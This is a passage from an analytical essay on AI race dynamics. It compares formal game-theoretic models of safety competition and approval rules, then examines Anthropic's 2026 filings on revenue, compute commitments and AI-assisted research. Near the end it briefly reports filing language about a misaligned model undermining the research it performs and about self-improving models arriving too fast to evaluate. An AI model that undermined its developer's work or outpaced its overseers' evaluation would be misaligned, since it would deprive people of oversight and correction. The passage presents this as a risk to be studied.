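*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an earlier model of the same pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

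A more skilled team can lose to a more reckless one. A team with ability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5, which is its ability minus its safety. A rival with ability 1.1 and safety 0.4 scores 0.7 and wins. The loser's precautions don't reduce the risk of disaster, which depends only on the winner's safety level and is 60 per cent in this case.

The race also depends on two other numbers, *μ* and *e*. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, so a large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The enmity between teams is *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, suggests that enmity between companies might be low because being first may bring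 only a modest advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy that all the firms care about.

In the simplest version, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of a disaster, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

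*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. As more teams join, each is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then change what the teams know. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* = 2:

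| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, are the safest in every case compared. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it. When every team knows everyone's ability, the most able team always wins, and its precautions depend on the size of its lead, ranging from complete safety when it is far ahead to almost none when it is barely ahead.

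*Racing to the Precipice* seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and a firm can hold back because it knows that speeding up would make its rival speed up too. Real developers revise their plans constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide on this point, provided developers can see what their rivals are doing.

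### Whether more competitors make the race worse

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors a year before co-writing the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. Each player in this model chooses *x*, the freedom it gives its technology. More freedom makes the technology stronger but also more dangerous. If the highest *x* that anyone chooses passes an unknown threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe, and *F*(*x*) is the probability of that. The expected payoff of player *i* is

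[1 − *F*(*x*_max)] × (*x*_i^*α* / Σ*x*_j^*α*) × *π*_i − *F*(*x*_max).

The fraction is the player's chance of winning, and *α* measures how decisive a technical lead is. Winning is worth *π*, losing is worth 0 and the catastrophe is worth −1.

A player that is more careful than the most reckless one reduces its own chance of winning without making the catastrophe any less likely. It therefore loosens its restrictions until it matches the most reckless player, and in equilibrium everyone chooses the same *x*. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium. A milder level can last only if

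*α* × (*N* − 1)/*N*² × *π*/(1 + *π*/*N*) ≤ *ε*,

where *N* is the number of players and *π* belongs to the player who most wants to win. Here *ε* stands for the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when everyone loosens restrictions by 1 per cent. The left side is the temptation to push ahead. If *π* is 0.1, it is about 0.024*α* with two players and 0.009*α* with ten, because a small technical improvement is less likely to decide the winner in a crowded contest. Two rivals are therefore the most dangerous number when players value winning much less than they fear the catastrophe. The condition also implies that three rivals are worse than two once *π* exceeds 1, that is, once the most eager player values victory more than it fears the catastrophe.

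In Polborn's model, players lose nothing directly by being cautious, and an extra player adds danger only if it is more reckless than all the others. In the 2026 model, firms must draw on a limited budget for safety. This is closer to how AI companies work, because chips running safety experiments can't train the next model at the same time. Gan also finds that labs race harder as their number grows, if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new lab adds a fixed danger of its own, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Even in *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own ability, and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for instance, going from two teams to five lowers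 the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

Merging firms would not necessarily end the race either. In the two-firm game, an owner of both firms would earn 20 if both made tools, but 34 − 4 = 30 if one raced. The owner would therefore still have one firm race, which creates half the risk of two competitors racing.

### If being first is worth less

All these results depend on a large reward for being first. Suppose the lone racer in the two-firm game earns 15 instead of 40, and nothing else changes. It now nets 15 − 6 = 9, less than the 10 it would get by making tools. The game then has two stable outcomes. If both firms make tools, neither gains by switching to racing, and if both race, a firm that stopped alone would get −4 instead of 3. A credible promise by one firm to make tools is now enough to persuade the other to do the same.

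Without such a promise, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If a firm thinks its rival will race with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 10 − 14*q* from making tools and 9 − 6*q* from racing. Making tools is better only when *q* is below one-eighth, so each firm would have to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that the other will not race. The smaller prize therefore makes restraint possible, but a little doubt about the rival is enough to make a firm race.

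Polborn finds something similar for *α*, the decisiveness of a technical lead. When it is high enough, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, even if the players care far more about surviving than winning. Gan tries to measure how much of the race the contest for the prize explains. Removing the contest before the shared danger closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common pace at a 75 per cent risk, and 69 per cent of it at a 25 per cent risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, the shares fall to 65 and 44 per cent. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would race at the assumed speed. The percentages therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, and evidence about its real strength has to come from elsewhere.

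### If the catastrophe does not fall on everyone

The threat of catastrophe deters a firm only if the firm thinks its own decision changes the odds. Suppose that one racer already created the full 20 per cent risk and a second added nothing. A firm whose rival was racing would then lose 12 on average from catastrophe, whether or not it raced too. Racing would earn it 15 and making tools 2, so racing would be better by 13 however large the catastrophe was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to the United States and China and concludes that a country gains no protection by waiting if ruin is equally likely whichever country wins the race.

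In the original game, the second racer adds risk, so the size of the catastrophe matters. If the catastrophe would cause each firm a loss of more than 130, a firm would rather make tools than join a rival that is already racing. If the loss would be more than 300, neither firm would race. The "someone else will build it anyway" argument is therefore strongest for a firm that believes its own work adds little to the danger.

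*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race in which disaster hits only the player who took the risk. Two players who always play safe expect 59 points each. A player who always plays unsafe against a safe rival expects 121.6 points if no disaster strikes, and the rival gets 5.4. Two unsafe players expect 68 each if they escape disaster. Below a disaster risk of about 51.5 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to play unsafe. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, both playing safe is also an equilibrium, and above that it is the only one. Being first is worth so much here that players take the risk until disaster is more likely than not, even though they bear all of it themselves. If the disaster also wiped out the safe player's 5.4 points, both playing unsafe would be an equilibrium at any risk short of certainty.

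In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster hits both firms, but each can respond to the other. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. As before, firms race at low risk, may either race or hold back together at intermediate risk, and can't sustain a race at high risk. What counts as high risk depends on the firms' profits and the progress of safety research. For example, if racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, and safety research advances at half the speed of an all-out race, keeping pace with safety research is better for both firms only when the risk from racing is at least about 10 per cent a year. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as the firms.

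### If the loser still has a business

In the two-firm game, the tool maker loses four-fifths of its revenue when its rival races. If it instead kept all 10, perhaps because hospitals or engineers still wanted its specialised product, it would net 10 − 6 = 4, more than the 3 it would get by racing too. It would no longer be under pressure to follow its rival into the race, but the rival could still net 34 by racing alone, so one firm would race and the other would make tools. The lone racer's prize would also have to fall to 15 before making tools became the better choice whatever the rival did.

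The formal models mostly leave out this kind of business. In Polborn's model, the losers get nothing. Gan excludes customer services from the labs' objective. Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose only how carefully to pursue AI, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concentrate on how firms racing to AGI divide their resources between speed and safety. Fudenberg and Koh let the firm that is behind keep earning, but only by selling a less advanced version of the same technology. These models are therefore much better at explaining why developers already pursuing AGI might cut corners on safety than why they chose AGI over narrow products. Tegmark and Aguirre's prediction is about that earlier choice, which depends on how much a company can earn by reaching AGI first and how much it can still earn from a specialised product if it doesn't.

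## Formal models of how rules change what firms build

An approval rule could change both of those amounts, because a company that raced might end up with nothing to sell, and its rival would then keep its customers. In the two-firm game without a rule, two tool makers net 10 each, a lone racer nets 34 and leaves the tool maker with −4, and two racers net 3 each. Suppose a racer must now spend 3 preparing its safety case and may sell its system only if it passes, which happens with probability *q*. A system that fails earns nothing and endangers nobody, so the prize and the risk both scale with *q*. Tools pass automatically, and a tool maker keeps its 10 if the racer fails.

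A lone racer then nets 34*q* − 3 on average. The tool maker gets −4 if the racer passes and 10 if it fails, which averages 10 − 14*q*. Two racers average 3*q* − 3 each if their systems are similar enough to pass or fail together.

| | Firm B makes tools | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A makes tools** | 10, 10 | 10 − 14*q*, 34*q* − 3 |
| **Firm A races** | 34*q* − 3, 10 − 14*q* | 3*q* − 3, 3*q* − 3 |

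If B makes tools, A does better by racing only when 34*q* − 3 is more than 10, which means *q* is above 13/34, or about 0.38. If B races, A does better by racing too only when 3*q* − 3 is more than 10 − 14*q*, which means *q* is above 13/17, or about 0.76. Below 0.38, making tools is the better choice whatever the other firm does. Between 0.38 and 0.76, one firm races and the other makes tools. Above 0.76, both race.

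| Pass probability | Lone racer nets | Tool maker facing a racer nets | Each of two racers nets | Outcome | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 7.2 | −2.4 | Both make tools | 0% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 3 | −1.5 | One races | 5% |
| 0.9 | 27.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 | Both race | 18% |

The numbers are illustrative, and a different prize or compliance cost would move the thresholds. As the pass probability *q* falls, the firms leave the race one at a time, so a moderately strict rule moves one firm to tools while the other keeps racing. The size of the range in which only one firm races depends on the two systems passing or failing together. If the regulator judged them independently, each racer could hope to be the only one to pass, and both would race once *q* was above 0.41.

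The risk of refusal accounts for most of the rule's effect in this game. With no compliance cost, the thresholds would fall only to 0.29 and 0.59. If a racer were certain to pass, the compliance cost would have to exceed 24 before tools were always the better choice. Compliance would therefore have to be extremely expensive to have the same effect as a real chance of refusal.

Under a strict rule, each firm nets 10 instead of the 3 it got from racing. A lax rule leaves both worse off than no rule, because they pay to comply and race anyway. A racer also has reason to improve its chance of passing the test. When *q* is 0.5, a lone racer would pay up to 3.4 to raise it to 0.6. It could spend that money on safety research or on lobbying for an easier test.

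### If tools need approval too

Automatic approval is a favorable assumption for tools. The Future of Life Institute's tiers, for example, would also require approval for many general tools. Suppose that tools also cost 3 to submit and pass with probability *t*. If its rival makes tools, a firm nets 10*t* − 3 from making tools and 34*q* − 3 from racing. Making tools is then better only if they are more than 3.4 times as likely to pass as superintelligence. A stricter test therefore favors tools only if superintelligence is much less likely to pass it than tools are.

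The game also assumes that a system that passes is just as dangerous as an untested one. If passing guaranteed safety, firms would have no catastrophe to fear and would race at lower pass probabilities, with one firm racing above 0.33 and both above 0.57. But the racing would be harmless as long as nobody used a system that had failed.

### If a racer can use what it cannot sell

Suppose that a share *k* of the prize and the risk comes from internal use, such as automating the company's own research, and that the approval rule, like most existing AI rules, doesn't cover it. The racer gets this share whatever the regulator decides, and the rest only if it passes. The effective probability is therefore

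*k* + (1 − *k*)*q*,

which takes the place of *q* in all the formulas above.

If *q* is 0.2 and *k* is 0, both firms make tools. If *k* rises to 0.5, the effective probability is 0.6 and the rule no longer keeps both firms out of the race. A firm that races alone nets 17.4, compared with the 10 it would get from tools, while its rival still makes tools and nets 1.6. When *q* is 0.2, the rule keeps both firms out of the race only if internal use supplies less than about 23 per cent of the prize.

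Even certain refusal might not stop a firm from racing. The firm wouldn't apply, so it would save the application cost of 3, and it would race if internal use supplied more than about 29 per cent of the prize. Internal use of an automated AI researcher could well supply more than that, so a sales rule would be weakest for the systems that most worry its supporters.

### Regulating the general model or the product

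In the two-firm game, the company that builds a system also seeks approval for it. But often one company trains a general model and others adapt it, so lawmakers have to decide whom to regulate. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model this case in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), with a general-purpose producer and a specialist that adapts the producer's model for one field. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. After the companies agree how to split the revenue, the producer chooses how safe to make its model, and the specialist can then make it safer.

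In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number and customers pay 1 for each unit of it. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With revenue split equally, the producer stops at 0.25, because adding more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist also adds 0.25 for the same reason. The product's safety is therefore 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

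Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.5. Safety then falls to 0.49, because the producer can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The specialist's cost rises to 0.240, but its revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The producer collects 0.245 at no cost, which is more than it made before.

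With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a badly chosen rule could lower safety by as much as a quarter. Below 0.375, the producer prefers to carry on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak rule lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful rules widens as the producer's share grows.

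A stronger rule on both companies can leave everyone better off. If the producer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and each company nets 0.25. A promise alone couldn't achieve this, because once the producer had reached 0.5, the specialist could gain by adding only 0.25. The specialist would then net 0.3125 and the producer 0.125. Expecting this, the producer would invest less from the start. Like a strict approval rule in the two-firm game, this rule works because it holds each company to something that benefits both. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

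In a second version, customers also pay for performance. If the regulator covers only the specialist, and performance and safety affect each other's cost, the producer spends only on performance and leaves safety to the specialist. A law aimed at finished products could therefore encourage the makers of general models to concentrate even more on capability. This result is the closest the formal model comes to predicting what companies would build, but it doesn't let the specialist replace the general model with a narrow system of its own.

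### What customers' losses do without a rule

Customers may push a developer toward safety even if the law doesn't. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a general language model and several competing businesses that use it. The businesses could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot does this loses its reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider bears none of the loss directly. But an agency will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents, so the provider gets part of the saving through its fee.

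But the provider gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety improvement would save each of ten agencies 1 unit, and bargaining gives the provider half of this. The improvement is worth 10 units to the industry but only 5 to the provider, which would refuse to spend 6 on it. The agencies would be willing to cover the difference together, but each negotiates its own fee, so nobody pays the provider for the full benefit.

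The agencies also invest in safety, for instance by training the model further on their own data. Competition usually makes them invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Suppose five agencies sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), doubling the safety data halves accident losses, and the provider adds little safety data of its own. By Tsoy's formulas, each product then has about 50 per cent more safety data behind it than the agencies would choose jointly. But each additional agency reduces the others' profits and how much safety investment is worthwhile for them. The provider has more reason to invest as it gains customers, because one improvement to its model benefits all of them. With enough customers, it may do so much that the agencies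 stop investing.

Minimum standards don't backfire in Tsoy's model, whether they apply to customers' products or require an audit of the provider. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the revenue split before anyone invests, so a provider that neglects safety loses none of its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it negotiates, and customers who face more safety work will pay it less. A weak rule on products is therefore more likely to backfire if long contracts protect the provider from its customers' reaction.

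Audits, fines and subsidies all raise safety investment, but at different costs:

- A moderate audit requirement can increase the industry's total profit, by making the provider supply safety that its customers would gladly have bought together. A very strict one may drive the provider out of the market.
- Fines for accidents give companies more to gain from preventing them, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI.
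- Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but the government has to find the money. It should subsidise the customers if they are doing some safety work themselves, and otherwise the provider.

Shifting existing liability from customers to the provider has no effect on safety, because the provider charges more for access. New liability gives the provider another reason to prevent accidents but also makes the business less profitable, so it raises safety only if training can prevent a large share of accidents.

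Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. Excluding catastrophic risks matters because the market incentive depends on losses that customers bear and can foresee. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives better advice, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Market pressure is therefore much better at preventing ordinary failures than at discouraging work on superintelligence.

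### Punishing unsafe firms or rewarding safe ones

Approval rules discourage racing by denying revenue to developers who race, but a government could also try to make the safer choice more attractive. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods in a model of a race that developers can run safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is cheaper and faster, but it can end in a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained. Developers in the model copy competitors who are doing well rather than calculating their best strategy.

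If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, developers as a group do better by working safely when the risk of disaster is above 33 per cent. But developers who copy successful rivals end up working safely only when the risk is above 78 per cent. Between these figures, unsafe developers win often enough that others copy them, even though everyone would do better if all worked safely.

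A safe developer can punish an unsafe one by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, which slows both of them down. If the punishment stops the unsafe developer completely, and the prize is large, safe work prevails over the whole of this middle range, even when the punisher has to stop as well. But when punishment slows the punisher only a little and the unsafe developer a lot, developers work safely even when the risk is below 33 per cent and faster work would have earned them more. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but they count only the developers' earnings, and in their model a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If outsiders were harmed too, fewer of these cases would count as over-regulation.

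Safe developers can also reward each other, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. This helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses half the normal speed of safe work and the recipient gains 1.5 times that speed, developers that give rewards outcompete unsafe ones once the risk is above 56 per cent. But developers that accept help without giving any do even better, so the givers remain rare. A government would avoid this problem because it doesn't have to compete with the firms it helps.

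Rewards usually reduce unsafe work less than punishment does, but they don't hold developers back when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when there is early evidence of high risk, as with new aircraft and medical products. By this reasoning, the case for an approval rule depends heavily on how dangerous lawmakers think superintelligence is before anyone has built it, and Tegmark and Ball disagree about that danger.

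### Paying the examiners

The pass probability also depends on how thoroughly the examiners check. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies regulatory markets, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to check that the companies meet them. In the main example, a good regulator detects 60 per cent of unsafe companies and a poor one detects none. Checking a company costs a good regulator 1 more than it costs a poor one, and the government has 1.2 per company to spend on encouraging regulators to be good.

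Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't work, because companies can see how good their regulator is and behave safely when it is good. A good regulator then catches nobody and ends up with a payoff of −1, compared with 0 for a poor one. Regulators therefore stop investing in better checks, and companies go back to unsafe work.

Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator the 1.2 and withdrawing it from any that misses an unsafe company. If companies behave safely only under a good regulator, the good regulator nets 0.2 and the poor one gets nothing. Regulators therefore gain by investing, as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost.

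Some instability remains. If all companies became safe regardless of who checked them, a poor regulator would keep its payment and net 1.2, six times as much as a good one. Regulators would then cut back, and unsafe work could return. If all companies were unsafe, even a good regulator would often lose its payment, so regulators would have little reason to improve. A larger payment would solve the second problem but also produce more over-regulation when risks are low.

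Bova and colleagues report that such a market balances safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does when the risks are uncertain. But the government still needs its own inspectors to find unsafe companies the regulators missed, and even they might discover some failures only after an accident. The model also assigns companies to regulators, so it leaves out the danger that companies would choose the most lenient one. In the two-firm game, both firms would switch from building tools to racing if lenient examiners raised a racer's probability of passing from 0.2 to 0.9, even if the law stayed the same.

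### Choosing a system or choosing how safe to make it

The two-firm game is the only one of these models in which a company chooses what kind of system to build. In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies choose how much safety and performance to add, and in Tsoy's, they choose how much to spend on safety. In Han and colleagues' model, developers choose whether to work safely or unsafely, and in Bova and colleagues' model, they can also make that choice depend on the regulator.

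Choosing safe development in these models is not much like choosing to build narrow tools. A safe developer in Han and colleagues' race still competes for the same prize as an unsafe one, whereas a toolmaker gives up that prize for a different business. Tsoy comes a little closer to representing the choice of tools, because customers can reject the general model and keep their old way of working, but they can't commission a narrow system.

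In these models, a rule can therefore improve safety without moving any money toward narrow AI. When Laufer and colleagues' stronger rule doubles safety, both companies still sell a product built on the general model and earn more from it than before, so the producer has more reason to keep training general models. The prediction that standards would change what companies build rests on simpler reasoning, like that of the two-firm game.

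## Revenue, costs and investment

The two-firm game used invented figures for what a racer and a tool maker could earn. Real figures are scarce because most frontier developers are private companies or parts of much larger ones. Anthropic has disclosed the most financial information. On 26 October 2026 it released its S-1, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It published third-quarter results a week later, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

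### Operating losses and paper losses

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Change in value of notes | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
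| 2025 | 4.6 | −8.1 | −34.3 | −42 |
| January to June 2026 | 16.3 | −0.7 | −72.4 | −80.7 |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −21.9 | −23.3 |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business. The net result also includes changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do the shares it owes these investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that accounting rules record this increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. Most of the net loss therefore comes from the rise in Anthropic's valuation.

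Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, between April and June 2026, then lost $567 million in the next three months. It had bought $5 billion of computing capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under a multi-year contract. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) identifies this purchase as a main cause of the loss. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

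OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027 and hasn't published comparable accounts. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* describes OpenAI's losses as deepening. The fullest figures are forecasts from November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported then that OpenAI expected annual revenue of at least $100 billion by 2028, with a loss of $47 billion, and $200 billion by 2030. Such forecasts deserve little confidence, because the same article gave Anthropic's revenue forecast for 2026 as $15.2 billion, and Anthropic's revenue was more than twice that in nine months.

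### One model for many customers

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that $2.4 billion of this went to serving paying customers, and estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs all its computing as a single pool and doesn't publish the exact split.

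Training a model costs the same whether a thousand companies use it or a million. In the first half of 2025, by these estimates, Anthropic spent $1.03 on computing for research and internal use for every dollar of revenue. A year later it spent 36 cents per dollar of revenue, although its total spending on this computing had grown fivefold. The cost of serving customers also fell, from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15.

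These proportions favour general models. Suppose ten industries would each pay $2 billion a year for AI, and serving them costs 15 per cent of that, leaving $17 billion. A general model that costs $6 billion to develop and serves all ten would make a profit of $11 billion. Ten narrow systems that cost $1 billion each to develop would make a profit of $7 billion. The general developer could also enter an eleventh industry for little more than the cost of finding customers, while the narrow developer would have to build another system.

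The comparison reverses if narrow systems are cheap enough. If each cost $100 million, the ten would make $16 billion. Some narrow systems are that cheap relative to a general model. AlphaFold, for example, used a tiny fraction of the computing that GPT-4 did. But much of Anthropic's growth has come from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. Those jobs mix many kinds of knowledge, so a system that does them well is already fairly general.

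Once a company has a general model, it tends to find more uses for it. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year before. Net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend from one year to the next, was about 900 per cent, meaning those customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. A firm that buys Claude for its programmers can also try it in its legal department, which it couldn't do with a narrow product like AlphaFold.

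### Wages as the market

A company whose AI does the work itself can compete for what a customer spends on staff, which is usually far more than the software budget that most software companies compete for. According to Mint, Anthropic estimated that knowledge workers worldwide did $40 trillion worth of work in 2025, and in effect presented that figure as its potential market. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, less than 0.2 per cent of that.

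No supplier would collect the full value of the work. If AI did a tenth of it at a tenth of the present cost, all suppliers together would earn $400 billion a year. That is a hundredth of the figure in the filing, but about six times what Anthropic earns now.

Developers selling AI as a substitute for paid labour can charge more for systems that need less human supervision. Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year. An assistant that makes her 10 per cent more productive is worth up to $10,000 a year to her employer. A system that does her job but needs her to spend half her time checking it is worth up to $50,000, and one that needs no checking is worth up to $100,000. Gwern argued that customers also gain by removing the human checker.

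There is little evidence that ordinary businesses are getting this much value. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo as saying AI has brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Customers can pay for experiments for a while without a return, but probably not at nine times the price each year. Programming may also have been unusually easy to automate, because a computer can quickly check whether code runs.

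### Short leads and long contracts

A developer has to keep improving its general model to hold on to this revenue. Anthropic told investors in a draft of its filing that new models drive usage and revenue, and that staying competitive takes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a disappointing release can slow revenue growth. Revenue grew by more than 140 per cent from the first quarter to the second but by only 47 per cent in the third, a slowdown Nolan (2026) reported from the amended filing in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames the slowdown largely on the models, because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He expected growth to recover after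 Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, which he thought was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next releases. If he is right, a lead may last only weeks or a few months.

The slowdown has other possible explanations. Some people claim that customers use less AI in the summer, and Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing, so it may have had too few chips to grow faster. Whichever mattered most, a developer in this position would take a risk by moving many chips from its next general model to a narrow system, because the narrow system might succeed and still earn less than the revenue lost on the general model.

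Anthropic has also committed to buying far more computing than its current sales can pay for. Its amended filing lists about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of this is due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion within 12 months of September 2026. Spread evenly, the $447.5 billion comes to about $105 billion a year, roughly one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

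IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* traces two other totals, $518 billion to an earlier confidential draft and $807 billion to a MarketWatch estimate that added possible spending to firm commitments. The $895.4 billion figure is the latest and comes from the company itself, although some of its contracts state only a maximum. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

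Much of this money is due whether or not Anthropic needs the chips. According to Reuters, Anthropic couldn't cancel about 80 per cent of the earlier total or had to pay it regardless of use. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no similar commitment and can leave at any time. Anthropic would still owe these payments if a safety rule delayed its next model by a year. A developer with such contracts has a strong reason to want tests that it can pass quickly.

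The contracts don't oblige Anthropic to build superintelligence, however. It can use the same chips to serve customers with today's models or to train narrower ones. But it needs revenue to pay for the contracts, and scientific tools that need little computing could hardly bring in enough.

Anthropic isn't short of money yet. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, then raised about $79 billion before fees by selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Together, this money would pay for about two years of the computing commitments even if Anthropic had no revenue. A rule that blocked sales would therefore take a long time to stop Anthropic from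 training models.

Several of the private buyers also supply Anthropic with chips or computing, so some of the money they invest will return to them as orders. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, sell it computing and resell Claude to their own customers, while also competing with it. They can therefore profit from larger general models even when Claude wins business from their own models.

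Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have unusually little power to demand growth. The seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders could give up revenue for safety even if every other shareholder objected, but they would find it harder to get out of the computing contracts.

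### AI that does AI research

A better model can help build its successor, which makes it valuable to its developer before anyone buys it. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, by the company's count. If such help let researchers get the same results with half the computing, it would save about $3 billion in six months at the rate of spending in the first half of 2026. The developer could spend the savings on more research, which would benefit every later model.

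In the approval game, a firm might keep racing under a ban on sales if internal use supplied more than about 29 per cent of the prize. Anthropic's accounts don't show whether its internal use exceeds that share, because they list what research costs but not how much of the research's value comes from Claude.

In Zvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Other reporting supports part of this reading. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a sentence from the list of risks in which Anthropic says its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research" and warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of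 risks* also reports self-improvement as a danger, because one model's flaws could pass to the next and new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate.

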